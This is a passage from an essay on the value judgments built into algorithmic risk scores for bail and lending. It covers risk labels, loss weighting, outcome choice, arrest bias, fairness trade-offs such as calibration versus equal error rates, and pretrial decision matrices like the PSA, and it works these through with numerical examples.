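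Johnson goes further. She argues that data alone never settle which general pattern to infer, so engineers need extra assumptions, and that nobody can cleanly separate the scientific reasons for those assumptions from social and political ones. Sterkenburg finds this argument too quick. An engineer might assume that the risk of missing court changes gradually with age simply because she believes it does. If she is wrong, she has made a factual mistake. Sterkenburg agrees that other considerations inevitably come in when people build a working system, but many of them are matters of convenience. For example, the designers of an early program for reading handwritten digits measured its errors by squaring them because their training method could not work with a simple count of mistakes, not because of any view about whom a misread digit would hurt.

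When a design choice goes beyond the evidence, we still need to know whether it affects who goes to jail or gets a loan, and whether the court or bank could have made it instead of the modeler.

### Calling a risk "low" or "high"

Rudner's original argument applies well to risk categories, because calling someone "high risk" means deciding that a probability is high enough to justify the label. In figures Mayson collected, people in the top category of the federal pretrial tool had only a 10% chance of a new arrest. Most of us would call a 10% chance of a plane crash high and a 10% chance of rain low. The label therefore reflects a judgment about how bad the outcome is as well as how likely it is.

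Categories also limit the thresholds a court can use. Suppose a tool reports "low" for risks below 10%, "moderate" for 10% to 30% and "high" for anything above that. A court that wants to detain only people whose risk is above 20% cannot do so, because the tool reports "moderate" for both a person at 12% and a person at 28%. The designer who set the categories has ruled out the court's threshold, perhaps without knowing what it was.

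Jeffrey's remedy works well here because if the tool reports the probability, each court can set its own threshold. The main objection is that a judge with a few minutes per case may find a word easier to use than a number. A county could meet that objection by choosing the words itself, after deciding what it wants to do at each level of risk.

Even a percentage can omit important information. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by generalizing his assumption about the form in which they must report their results. In the Pennington County validation study, Native American defendants with the lowest failure-to-appear score missed court far more often than white defendants with the same score. A county that gave its judges one combined figure for that score would be judging that the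 difference wasn't important enough to report.

The county could report a separate figure for each group and say how few cases each came from. It could also break the results down by age, charge and courthouse. At some point it has to stop, and what it can safely leave out depends on how much harm the omission might do. Rudner was right at least that no modeler can avoid this judgment completely, though it is often minor and the county can publish the details so that others can check it.

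### A cost ratio hidden in the training

Training adjusts a model to minimize the total penalty for its errors, which is calculated by a formula called the loss function. Under some loss functions, such as squared error, the average penalty is smallest when the model predicts the true probability. If 20 of every 100 similar defendants miss court, the prediction with the lowest average squared error for that group is 20%.

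A designer can also make some errors count more than others. Suppose the designer decides that failing to predict a missed hearing is four times as bad as a false alarm, and so gives each defendant who missed court four times the weight. The 20 who missed court now count as 80, as many as the 80 who appeared. The best prediction for the group rises from 20% to 80 / 160, or 50%, although nothing about the defendants has changed.

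A judge who took that 50% for a real probability would greatly overestimate the risk. A program that detained people at a score of 50% or more would be detaining them at a real probability of 20% or more. That threshold suits a court that shares the designer's four-to-one ratio, but a court that would choose a different ratio could not tell from the score that the designer had used this one.

Johnson uses the loss function to illustrate how social values enter an algorithm, since the penalty for a mistake should ideally match the real losses it causes. But modelers can keep this judgment out of the prediction by training the model to estimate the true probability, checking its calibration, and leaving the court to apply the four-to-one ratio as a threshold. This may not give the same decisions as building the ratio into the loss function, because a simple model cannot fit every group equally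 well, and extra weight on some errors changes where it fits best. Still, a court that sets the ratio itself can see it and change it without anyone retraining the model.

### Two labels can rank the same people differently

A calibrated probability is still the probability of a particular event, and someone has to choose that event. Lewis and Grant are two imaginary defendants. Lewis has many arrests for shoplifting but nearly always comes to court. Grant has a short record, faces an assault charge and has missed several hearings.

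| Outcome label | Lewis | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 45% | 15% |
| New violent arrest | 2% | 8% |
| Missed court date | 10% | 30% |

Suppose every number in the table is correct. A model trained on arrests of any kind rates Lewis as three times as risky as Grant, while a model trained on arrests for violent crimes rates Grant as four times as risky as Lewis. In New York City, the legal objective covers only court appearance, so the last row applies, and Grant is again the riskier of the two.

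Suppose a court wants to prevent violence but has only the score for any new arrest. It detains both men at a threshold of 10%, only Lewis at 30%, and neither at 50%. It cannot detain Grant and release Lewis at any threshold, because Lewis has the higher score.

The court could make that decision if the modeler predicted the outcomes separately. For simplicity, leave missed hearings aside and assume that nobody has more than one new arrest. Lewis then has a 43% chance of a nonviolent arrest and a 2% chance of a violent one. Grant's chances are 7% and 8%. Let a nonviolent arrest count as 1 unit of harm and a violent arrest as w units. For every 100 defendants like each of them, the expected harm from release is:

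- Lewis: 43 + 2w
- Grant: 7 + 8w

The two are equal when w is 6. A court should worry more about Grant if it thinks a violent arrest is more than six times as bad as a nonviolent one, and more about Lewis if it thinks it is less than that.

Choosing a single label also sets how much weight each kind of arrest gets. Training on any new arrest weights nonviolent arrests the same as violent ones (w = 1), so a shoplifting counts as much as a stabbing. Training only on violent arrests gives nonviolent ones no weight. Whoever picks the label makes this choice, even if they picked it only because that column of the database was the most complete.

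If the court sets w to 10, the expected harm is 63 units for Lewis and 87 for Grant. If it also thinks that detaining 100 people does 70 units of harm, it should detain Grant and release Lewis. No threshold on the any-arrest score would produce that result. The court has moved the choice between labels into its decision rule, where the public can see the weights and object to them.

The PSA partly addresses this problem by reporting three outcomes separately. But its new-arrest score still combines trivial offences with serious ones, and its yes-or-no flag for violence doesn't give a probability of violent arrest to courts that want to weight one.

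Splitting the label further leaves the model fewer examples of each outcome to learn from. If 3% of 2,000 released defendants have a new violent arrest, the model has only 60 examples. Someone also has to define "violent". If the modeler combines threats with beatings, a court that thinks they belong in different categories cannot separate them afterward. Predicting outcomes separately therefore moves much of the choice of label into the decision rule, but whoever defines the outcomes always makes some of that choice.

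### The period the label covers

The modeler also has to decide how long to watch for the outcome. Suppose a $12,000 loan is due in 60 monthly instalments of $200, ignoring interest. A borrower who stops after 6 payments still owes $10,800, while one who stops after 54 owes $1,200. Training a model only on first-year defaults leaves out the second borrower's default, while training it on defaults at any time counts both equally, although the first costs the bank nine times as much. A bank that cares only about profit can avoid this problem by predicting how much money it will lose, but a bail court has no common unit for its losses.

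In bail, a label that records whether a defendant is arrested before his case ends depends partly on how slow the court is. Suppose two defendants each have a 3% chance of a first new arrest in any month. If one case lasts two months and the other lasts twelve, their chances of an arrest before the case ends are about 6% and 31%. The second defendant looks five times as risky only because his case takes longer. Detaining him until the end would prevent more arrests on average, but it would also keep him in jail six times as long. A court that applies the same threshold to both men ignores that extra time. It could instead compare the monthly risk with the harm of a month in jail.

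### What the label leaves out

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) describes how developers often reduce a broad aim to one or two measurable outcomes. A college might care about many things but admit students according to their predicted grades. The resulting mistakes are called omitted payoff bias, because the outcome label leaves out something that the decision-maker cares about, or should.

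In bail, the usual labels are arrests and missed hearings, while a judge may also consider the defendant's well-being or whether he looks after someone. The earlier court counts every detention as a harm and has a threshold of 20%. If it thinks that jailing a single parent does twice as much harm, because the children suffer too, the threshold for that parent is 40%. The court can make this adjustment without changing the model, as long as it knows about the children and has a rule that takes them into account.

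Other omissions require a new prediction. The model in the New York City study, for example, predicted only missed court dates. A judge who also worried about violence would have needed an estimate of how likely it was, as well as a view of how bad it would be.

Most tools also predict only what will happen after release. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, developers usually treat the result of detention as known, since a person in jail cannot miss court. But if someone loses a job and a home because of a month in jail, they might be more likely to commit a crime later. A label that covers only the time before trial would leave out that crime, so any decision rule that relied on the label would not account for it.

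The risk also depends on what else the court does. Mitchell and colleagues list alternatives to choosing only between release, bail and detention, including text-message reminders, transport to court and help with childcare. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court if released without help and a 12% chance if the court sends reminders. If the court detains people whose risk is above 15%, it should release him and send the reminders. But if the model's data come from a county that never sent reminders, the court will see only the 20% estimate and jail him. Better weights cannot correct this, because nobody has estimated his risk with reminders.

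Loans raise the same problem. A lender could offer a longer loan at a lower interest rate, and an applicant who would struggle to pay $400 a month might manage $250. An estimate of default risk therefore applies to particular loan terms, and a bank that has only offered those terms has little evidence about the risk under others.

A default label also omits what the loan is worth to the applicant. Mitchell and colleagues note that refusing someone a loan for education is likely to affect their life very differently from refusing a loan of similar size for a vacation home. In the earlier loan example, counting a refused applicant's $500 loss raised the threshold from 14.3% to 20%. If a bank counted this loss for a student but not for a vacation-home buyer, and both had an 18% risk of default, it would lend to the student and refuse the buyer. The bank normally knows what the loan is for, so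 it could include this difference in its rule, but it may have no reason to, since the loss falls on the student.

Refusing a loan can also hurt people other than the applicant. If a bank turns down one member of a family, another may find it harder to repay an existing loan. A bank that evaluates each application separately doesn't account for this. To do so, it would need to know which borrowers depend on each other, and default records for individuals don't contain that information.

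### Which facts the model may use

Changing a model's inputs can reverse how it ranks two people, and people sometimes restrict inputs for moral reasons. Mitchell and colleagues report that, in one author's experience, recent updates to a pretrial tool stopped missed hearings from counting against a defendant after a set time. Credit reports in the United States similarly drop bankruptcies after seven or ten years, depending on the type.

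Suppose 100 defendants have not missed a hearing in the past two years. Twenty of them missed one before that, and 4 of those 20 would miss court again if released. Of the 80 who have never missed a hearing, 8 would. A model that leaves out missed hearings more than two years old gives all 100 defendants a risk of 12%. A model that includes them gives the 20 a risk of 20% and the 80 a risk of 10%. Both models are calibrated. With a threshold of 15%, the court releases all 100 defendants under the first model but detains 20 under the second.

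The second model gives the court more information about who will miss a hearing. The reason to prefer the first is that people should eventually be able to leave an old mistake behind. The modeler could report both estimates and let the judge choose, but a judge who saw the higher number could infer an old missed hearing, which the time limit is meant to keep from counting. To give defendants this fresh start, the modeler has to make the value judgment before the judge sees a score.

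Other gaps in the inputs have no such justification. Some records of past repayment cover only loans from formal banking institutions. Mitchell and colleagues note that immigrant communities have, at least historically, relied more on informal lending, so these records can understate how reliably some people repay. An applicant who has paid back ten loans from relatives and neighbours may look the same as one who has never borrowed. A bank that raised its threshold to approve the first applicant would also approve everyone else with an empty record. The bank needs better information to tell these applicants apart.

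### Arrests and crimes

Courts want to prevent crime, but the databases record arrests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if police are more likely to arrest some people than others for the same crime, those people will look more criminal in the data even if everyone offends at the same rate.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 released defendants, 30 of whom commit a crime before trial. The police arrest 15 of the 30 in the first neighbourhood and 6 in the second. A model that correctly predicts each neighbourhood's arrest rate will give people in the first a risk of 15% and people in the second a risk of 6%. With a threshold of 10%, a court would detain everyone from the first neighbourhood and release everyone from the second, although people in both are equally likely to commit a crime.

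A calibration check would not reveal the problem, because it compares the model's predictions with the same arrest records. If the court knew that the police caught half of the offenders in one place and a fifth in the other, it could correct both estimates to 30%. But crimes that never led to an arrest are missing from the records, so the court would need another source of evidence, such as a survey of victims. Arrest records can also overstate crime, since police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing wrong.

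No set of weights in a decision rule can make up for this missing information. A court can decide that a violent crime is ten times as bad as a theft, but it cannot work out from arrest records alone how many of either the police missed. It can publish its doubts about the label, give less weight to the score, or rely more on an outcome it can observe directly, such as missed hearings. Even so, whether the PSA counts a missed hearing depends on how the court responded, so a defendant's record may depend partly on how strict the judge was.

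Mitchell and colleagues add that even a perfect record of crimes would reflect how society defines crime. This is true, but it is a different kind of problem for a court. A judge has to apply the criminal law as the legislature wrote it, with or without a risk score, but has no similar duty to treat an arrest as a crime.

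## The same threshold for everyone, or different ones for groups

Suppose a court has chosen a suitable outcome label and has a calibrated score for it. If the court applies the same threshold to everyone, it may still jail harmless people in one group much more often than in another. The court can widen, narrow or close this gap by changing its decision rule without changing the score, although people often describe the gap as a fault in the algorithm.

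### One score and two groups

Suppose a score assigns one of four risks to each of 1,000 defendants from group A and 1,000 from group B. It is calibrated within each group, so a score of 30% means a 30% risk of crime in both.

| Risk | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 560 | 880 |
| 20% | 200 | 80 |
| 30% | 80 | 20 |
| 50% | 160 | 20 |

In group A, 20% of people would commit a crime, and in group B, 12% would. The court counts every detention as a harm and thinks preventing one crime is worth four detentions, so its threshold is 25%.

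Group A has 800 harmless people, and the court jails 136 of them, a false positive rate of 17%. Group B has 880, and the court jails 24, a rate of 2.7%. A harmless person in group A is about six times as likely to go to jail as one in group B, even though the court treats everyone with the same score the same way. The gap arises because a much larger share of the harmless people in group A have high scores, and the court cannot tell them apart from people with the same scores who would offend.

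The court can make the two rates equal by raising the threshold to 40% for group A and lowering it to 15% for group B.

| | 25% for everyone | 40% for A, 15% for B |
|---|---|---|
| Jailed from group A | 240 | 160 |
| Jailed from group B | 40 | 120 |
| False positive rate, group A | 17% | 10% |
| False positive rate, group B | 2.7% | 10% |
| Crimes by released defendants | 200 | 208 |

The court jails 280 people whether it uses one threshold or two. With two, 80 people from group A with a 30% risk go home, and 80 people from group B with a 20% risk go to jail instead. Those released commit 24 crimes, while jailing the others prevents 16, so there are eight more crimes. There are also eight more harmless people in jail. If people mostly commit crimes against members of their own group, the extra victims will be in group A, so the change helps that group's defendants but harms some of their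 neighbours.

No single way of weighing crimes against detentions can justify both thresholds. Releasing someone with a 30% risk makes sense only if preventing a crime is worth less than about 3.3 detentions, while jailing someone with a 20% risk makes sense only if preventing a crime is worth at least five detentions. A court that uses both thresholds needs another reason, which might be that it thinks detention does more harm to people in group A, or that it values equal false positive rates enough to accept eight more crimes.

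### Why a better score does not remove the choice

Except in special cases, no score can be calibrated and also treat harmless people in both groups alike, so a modeler can't avoid the problem by designing a better score. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) cites a proof of this by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan.

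Suppose that harmless people have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that people who would offend have the same average score, y, in both groups. Let p be the share of a group who would offend. The group's average score is then (1 − p)x + py. If the score is calibrated, this average must equal p, so

x + p(y − x) = p.

This has to hold for p = 0.20 in group A and for p = 0.12 in group B. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.08(y − x) = 0.08, so y − x = 1. Then x must be 0 and y must be 1, which means the score predicts perfectly. With any realistic score, the averages will differ when the groups offend at different rates. In the example, harmless people have an average score of 17.4% in group A and 11.5% in group B.

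Equal rates of offending would not guarantee equal false positive rates either. Suppose everyone in one group has a 20% risk of offending, while half of another group have a 5% risk and half have a 35% risk, so both groups average 20%. If the court jails everyone whose risk is above 25%, it jails nobody from the first group and half of the second, including 41% of those in the second group who would not have offended.

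A court can still keep a calibrated score and equalise the false positive rates, as above, but it usually has to set a different threshold for each group.

### What fairness constraints cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues treat fairness as a constraint on a court that wants to prevent as many violent crimes as it can for a given amount of detention. They prove that under several common fairness requirements, the best decision rule still uses thresholds, but generally a different one for each group.

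To see why, suppose a court jails some members of a group who have a 20% risk and releases others who have a 30% risk. On average, seven people at 20% include 5.6 who would not commit a crime, and so do eight people at 30%. The court can therefore release seven people at 20% and jail eight at 30% without changing the group's false positive rate, and it will prevent an average of 2.4 crimes instead of 1.4. It can keep making such swaps until everyone it jails is at least as risky as everyone it releases, which means it is using a threshold.

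To estimate the trade-offs, the researchers used records from Broward County, Florida, compiled by the news organisation ProPublica. The sample contained 3,377 Black and white defendants with scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool. Each had either spent two years out of custody without an arrest for a violent crime or been arrested for one within two years. The researchers trained their own model to predict such an arrest without using race, and it ranked defendants by risk slightly more accurately than COMPAS. For each fairness requirement, they then looked for the thresholds that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data, fitting the model and thresholds on 70% of the cases and measuring the results on the rest.

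With a single threshold, a court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no arrest for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The table gives the estimated downsides of three ways to reduce these disparities.

| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
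|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

In a county with 1,000 defendants and 300 jail places, equal false positive rates would mean jailing about 42 lower-risk people instead of the same number of higher-risk ones. A 7% increase in violent crime is a serious harm, though a court could reasonably accept it to end a disparity between false positive rates of 32% and 14%. The estimates rest on arrests over two years, and a defendant may wait much less time for trial, so they should not be read as forecasts for bail. They also depend on the choice to detain 30% of defendants.

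Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that a single threshold maximises safety and holds people to the same standard regardless of race, but they do not tell courts which rule to adopt. They also suggest ways to reduce the harm without using two thresholds. A court could collect better data, supervise risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them, or raise the threshold for everyone. In the example with groups A and B, raising the threshold to 40% would cut the false positive rates to 10% and 1.1%. The court would jail 100 fewer people and accept 30 more crimes.

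Corbett-Davies and Goel defend the same approach more generally, arguing that it is often best to estimate risk as accurately as possible and then treat people with similar risks alike. In a 2023 version of their review, they and three co-authors go further, arguing that common fairness requirements typically lead to policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning roughly that another policy would do better by everyone's standards.

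Part of the two-threshold rule above shows how a requirement can have this effect. Raising group A's threshold to 40% already cuts its false positive rate to 10%. Lowering group B's threshold closes the rest of the gap by jailing 80 more people from group B, 64 of them harmless, and doesn't help harmless people in group A. It prevents 16 crimes, which by the court's own standard justify only 64 detentions. Someone who values equal rates for their own sake can accept this loss, but wanting to help group A is no reason to accept it.

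Thresholds can still differ between groups when the payoffs differ. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention that lending more readily to minority applicants might distribute wealth more productively in the long run and help repair past underinvestment in their communities. If so, loans repaid by these applicants do more good, and the usual formula sets a higher risk threshold for them.

### The case for equal error rates

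Supporters of a single threshold compare people who pose the same risk, while Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, compare people who would behave the same way. They argue that two applicants who would both repay a loan should have the same chance of getting it, whatever their race. They call this equal opportunity. In a loan decision, it means equal false positive rates, since a false positive is the refusal of someone who would have repaid.

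Equalized odds, a stricter requirement, also gives people who would default the same chance of getting a loan in every group. For bail, this would mean that each kind of error occurs at the same rate in every group. The two thresholds for groups A and B don't achieve that, because the court still releases 60% of the people in group A who would offend and 73% of those in group B. Meeting both requirements usually takes some randomness. A bank might approve everyone below one level of risk, refuse everyone above another, and draw lots for the people in between.

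Hardt and colleagues tested the requirements on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, for people recorded as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. The researchers imagined a lender that makes money on people with a default risk below 18%, which was the average risk at a commonly used cutoff score of 620. They calculated how much of the maximum profit the lender would keep under various rules.

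| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cutoff score for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

With one cutoff score, Black people who would not default found it much harder to qualify than other people who would not default. Equal opportunity removed that difference and reduced the lender's profit by about 7%, less than a quarter of the reduction under equal approval rates. But the lender is hypothetical, and the researchers counted default on any account partly because that measure shows the differences between the rules more clearly. At the same cutoff, the risk of default on a new loan was only about 2%.

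Using one cutoff score for everyone also earned the lender slightly less than the maximum profit. To earn the most, the lender would set a different cutoff for each race, at the score where that group's risk of default reached 18%. The same score meant a somewhat different risk in different groups, so a single cutoff could approve one applicant and reject another with the same risk.

Equal opportunity also shifts the burden of poor predictions from good borrowers to the lender. The credit scores predicted default less accurately for minority groups than for white people. Under a single threshold, a lender with poor information about a small group can refuse many good borrowers in that group and lose little money. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to approve the same share of good borrowers in that group as in others, and it will lose money on defaults until it can tell which applicants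 are likely to repay. Hardt and colleagues argue that this gives the lender a reason to collect better data.

This argument applies better to a bank than to a bail court. A bank pays for its own bad loans and can invest in better predictions. If a court lowers the threshold for group B to match the error rate in group A, it detains more harmless defendants in group B, who can do nothing to improve the court's data.

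Error rates also don't show how a lender arrived at its scores. Hardt and colleagues compare a lender that uses wealth, which directly affects repayment, with one that also uses a trait such as the language spoken at home, which only indicates an applicant's group. They construct a case in which both lenders have identical records of group, score and repayment, so a test of error rates must give both the same result. Yet many people would object only to the lender that uses home language. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend the test for finding possible problems and say that passing it does not prove a system fair.

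### Keeping the best prediction and changing its use

Someone who wants more equal results could change the model, for instance by hiding race from it, or change the decision rule. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue for changing the rule. They say a planner who cares about equity should use the same prediction function as one who doesn't, and can then set different thresholds for different groups. In their college admissions example, including variables such as race in the model could make the results both more equitable and more efficient.

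Information about a group can help its members because the same record may indicate different risks in different groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that women are typically less likely to commit a violent crime than men with similar criminal histories. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have the same record, and 20 of the men and 10 of the women would offend. A model that ignores sex gives all of them a risk of 15%. With a threshold of 12%, a court would jail all the women because the men's higher rate raises the estimate. A model that includes sex gives the women a risk of 10%, and the court releases them. For this reason, some places, including Wisconsin, have adopted separate risk tools for women.

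If the planner also wanted to be more lenient to women than to men with the same risk, she could raise the risk threshold for women. She would still need accurate estimates to know which women to release and how many crimes would follow. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) develops this social-planner approach using welfare economics.

The argument is strong for a planner who controls the decision rule and cares only about what happens to people, but weaker for anyone who cares about which facts the state uses. A court that ignores old missed hearings to give defendants a fresh start knowingly accepts a less accurate model, and someone might likewise object to using race even if it improves accuracy. The case is also different for a planner who controls the model but not the judge's decisions.

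### Poor data, biased labels and the law

Holding everyone to the same threshold is only as fair as the risk estimates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both racial groups, 20% of defendants would reoffend, and the official jails anyone whose estimated risk is above 30%. He uses Black defendants' records to sort them into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all 20%. His scores are calibrated in both groups and he applies the same threshold to everyone, yet he jails only Black defendants.

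In redlining, lenders discriminated by judging applicants by their neighbourhood and ignoring evidence that individual minority applicants could repay. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that any organisation had deliberately left information out of its risk scores, but carelessness or incomplete records could have similar effects. Detecting the problem requires examining how the model works and what data went into it, as well as its scores.

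When labels are biased, neither a single threshold on the score nor equal false positive rates will reliably hold everyone to the same risk of crime. In the two neighbourhoods described earlier, 30% of released defendants commit a crime, but police arrest half of the offenders in one and a fifth in the other. A court that wants a 20% threshold for crime should therefore use a threshold of 10% on the arrest score in the first neighbourhood and 4% in the second. Equalising false positive rates would not reliably lead to these thresholds, because offenders the police missed appear harmless in arrest records, which makes the measured error rates wrong as well.

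The problem is probably smaller for violent crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite research by Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, who found that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences was in line with victims' reports about offenders and people's reports of their own offending. This supports the Broward County study's use of violent arrests, but not a county's use of a tool that counts arrests of every kind.

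The law may bar US courts from setting different thresholds by race. A court that releases a Black defendant and detains a white defendant with the same risk classifies people by race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote in 2017 that judges would probably apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in constitutional law. The government would have to show that it needed the classification to serve a compelling interest, which has probably become harder since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions in 2023. Lenders face separate restrictions under federal lending law.

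### Hiding the group from the model but not from the judge

The rules above assume that a court applies its threshold to the score. A judge who makes the final decision can often see which group a defendant belongs to, even if the model does not use that information. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that leaving group membership out of the model can then lead to a wider gap between groups than including it.

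Suppose two defendants have the same record, but one is from group A and the other is from group B. Among people with that record, the true risk is 22% in group A and 18% in group B, and the groups are equally large. The judge believes the risks are 40% and 20%. A model that ignores group membership reports 20% for both defendants. The judge learns that she has been overestimating risk in general, so she lowers both estimates by ten points, to 30% and 10%. She has learned nothing about the difference between the groups, so her estimates remain 20 points apart.

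A second model, which includes group membership, gives estimates of 22% and 18%. If the judge knows that these are based on plenty of data, she will move her own estimates close to them, and the gap between hers will shrink to about four points. With a threshold of 25%, she would have jailed the defendant from group A after seeing the first model's estimate, but she releases both defendants after seeing the second model's. If the court had acted automatically on the model's estimates, the first model, which ignored group membership, would have produced no gap.

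In the simplest version of the mathematical model, the remaining gap is a weighted average of the gap the judge believed in and the true gap. More data give the true gap more weight. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The judge overestimates the difference between the groups but wants to be accurate and will change her mind when she sees good evidence.
- The model reports simple averages from a large and unbiased set of past cases.
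- The judge sees only the prediction for the case in front of her.

Gillis and colleagues work with numerical estimates and do not formally analyse decisions to release or detain, though they expect similar results with thresholds.

They also ran an online experiment, whose results they describe as preliminary, in which 1,241 people guessed how well others had done on a maths test. Each participant saw a test-taker's age, sex and education, along with an average score for other test-takers. Some averages combined men and women, and others covered only people of the same sex as the test-taker. Women had done better overall, but participants who saw the combined averages guessed that men had. Among those who saw separate averages, the difference between guesses for men and for women was indistinguishable from zero.

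This fits the prediction less well than it first appears. When the researchers compared men and women of similar age and education, participants who saw the combined averages rated them about equally, while those who saw separate averages rated the women higher. The participants seem to have misunderstood how education relates to maths scores for each sex. The mathematical model compares people who differ only in their group, and the participants did not start with the exaggerated belief it assumes about such people. The experiment is some evidence that people use group-specific information to correct their mistakes, but it doesn't show that judges hold exaggerated beliefs or would give them up.

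Before relying on this result, a county would need to know why its judges treat the groups differently. A judge who overestimates the risk in group A may change her decisions when she sees more accurate estimates. A judge who knows the true risks but is harsher towards group A has a lower threshold for that group, and better estimates give her no reason to change it.

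## Bail rules written in advance as recommendations

A court that gives its judges recommendations has to choose thresholds before it knows who the defendants will be. Counties that use the PSA do this in their decision matrices, and Kentucky's legislature did it for the whole state in 2011. In both cases, one group designed the score and another decided what judges should do with it.

### From nine facts to a recommendation

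The PSA's designers used about 750,000 past cases to decide how many points to give each of nine facts about a defendant. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) list the nine facts in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*. The table below combines two of them, past misdemeanour convictions and past felony convictions, in one row.

| Fact | Failure to appear | New arrest | Violent arrest |
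|---|---|---|---|
| Current charge is violent | | | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or under |
| Another charge was pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Past conviction | 1 | 1, or 2 for both a misdemeanour and a felony | 1 |
| Past violent convictions | | 1, or 2 for three or more | 1, or 2 for three or more |
| Past sentence to jail or prison | | 2 | |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 2, or 4 for two or more | 1, or 2 for two or more | |
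| Missed hearing before that | 1 | | |
| Aged 22 or under | | 2 | |

The first column has a maximum total of 7 and the second a maximum of 13. A fixed conversion turns these totals into the two scores. For example, totals of 3 and 4 for failure to appear both become a score of 4. The third column produces only the violence flag, which is raised when the total reaches 4.

Owen, an invented defendant, is 30. Police arrest him for shoplifting while he is awaiting trial on another charge. He has one past conviction, for a misdemeanour that brought no jail time, and he missed a hearing last year. He gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points on the failure-to-appear scale, which convert to a score of 4. He gets 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 points on the new-arrest scale, which also convert to a score of 4. He has only 2 points towards the violence flag.

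These scores would be the same in any county that uses the PSA, but the recommendation depends on the local matrix. In the matrix that Dane County, Wisconsin, used during a randomised trial of the PSA, the recommendation was release on a signature bond, with no money to post, if both scores were below 5. If either score was 5 or 6, the recommendation was cash bail. Owen, with two scores of 4, would get the signature bond recommendation.

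He is close to a cash bail recommendation, though. He would get one if he had missed two hearings last year, because his failure-to-appear score would be 5. He would also get one if he had the same record but were 22, because his age would raise his new-arrest score to 5.

The matrix also depends on a choice about how to combine two kinds of risk. It recommends cash bail for someone who scores 5 for failure to appear and 2 for new arrest, but not for Owen. If a county added the two scores together instead, Owen would rank as the higher risk, with a total of 8 against 7. The PSA gives no reason to prefer either method.

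The county skipped the grid and automatically recommended cash bail for anyone with a violence flag, a serious violent charge or an extradition from elsewhere. This rule covered 347 of the 1,891 cases in the trial. For defendants with a violence flag, the county was therefore using the 4-point threshold that the PSA's national designers had set.

### Who writes the matrix

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) leaves each county to write its own matrix. Its presentation *Best Practices in Pretrial Moving to a Release Conditions Matrix* (2021) advised Dane County to replace its old version and suggested doing so through a subcommittee of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and pretrial staff, who would discuss legal principles, research, the county's pretrial resources and any local data. None of these topics directly covers how many people it is worth burdening to prevent one missed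 hearing, but the subcommittee decides this when it chooses where each row of the grid changes.

APPR also tries to limit the answers. It told Dane County to leave detention and financial conditions out of the matrix, to stop raising the recommendation because of the charge, and to avoid colours, especially orange and red. *Promoting Success*, another of its guides, advises counties to express scores as a likelihood of success. A 20% risk of missing court then becomes an 80% chance of appearing, which is the same estimate but might well give a judge a different impression. *Responsible Use of the PSA*, which APPR issued with the funder Arnold Ventures, describes moving courts away from relying on jail and financial conditions as part of the purpose.

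A matrix with detention removed ranks only conditions of release. A judge who is considering detention then has to find a threshold somewhere else, usually in a statute that gives no number.

Counties have attached very different actions to similar scores. Dane County's old matrix recommended cash bail for a failure-to-appear score of 6. Around Albuquerque, the same score used to lead to "Detain/Max Conditions". In Utah, Davis County's *Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* gives people at its high-risk levels additional court reminders, help getting to court, or both, and may have them report by phone, online or in person.

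These differences may come from the counties' resources rather than from different views about how bad a missed hearing is. Davis County may have staff to call people before a hearing, and another county may not. If the calls reduce missed hearings, Davis County can release people whose predicted risk would be too high for release in the other county. But a county that has no reminder service because it never paid for one has also made a choice, and defendants bear some of the consequences.

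A county that copies another's matrix can adopt a threshold that nobody intended. Suppose that two counties use the same matrix, which recommends jail for failure-to-appear scores of 5 and above, but 20% of defendants with a score of 5 miss court in the first county and 40% do in the second. That cutoff is right in both counties only if a needless detention is a quarter as bad as a missed hearing in the first and two-thirds as bad in the second.

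### Looking for a better rule in the data

It is hard for a county to improve its matrix by studying what happened under the old one, because a fixed rule gives everyone with the same scores the same recommendation. In Dane County, the matrix never recommended release on signature for anyone with a failure-to-appear score of 6, so there is no record of how judges or defendants respond to that recommendation in such cases.

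Ben-Michael and colleagues deal with this by considering every pattern of effects that fits the data and a few stated assumptions, then choosing the rule that does best if the least favourable pattern is true. They call the new rule "safe" because, with a chosen level of confidence, it should do no worse on average than the old one. Their data come from the Dane County trial, in which one judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendations in 948 randomly chosen cases and not in the other 943.

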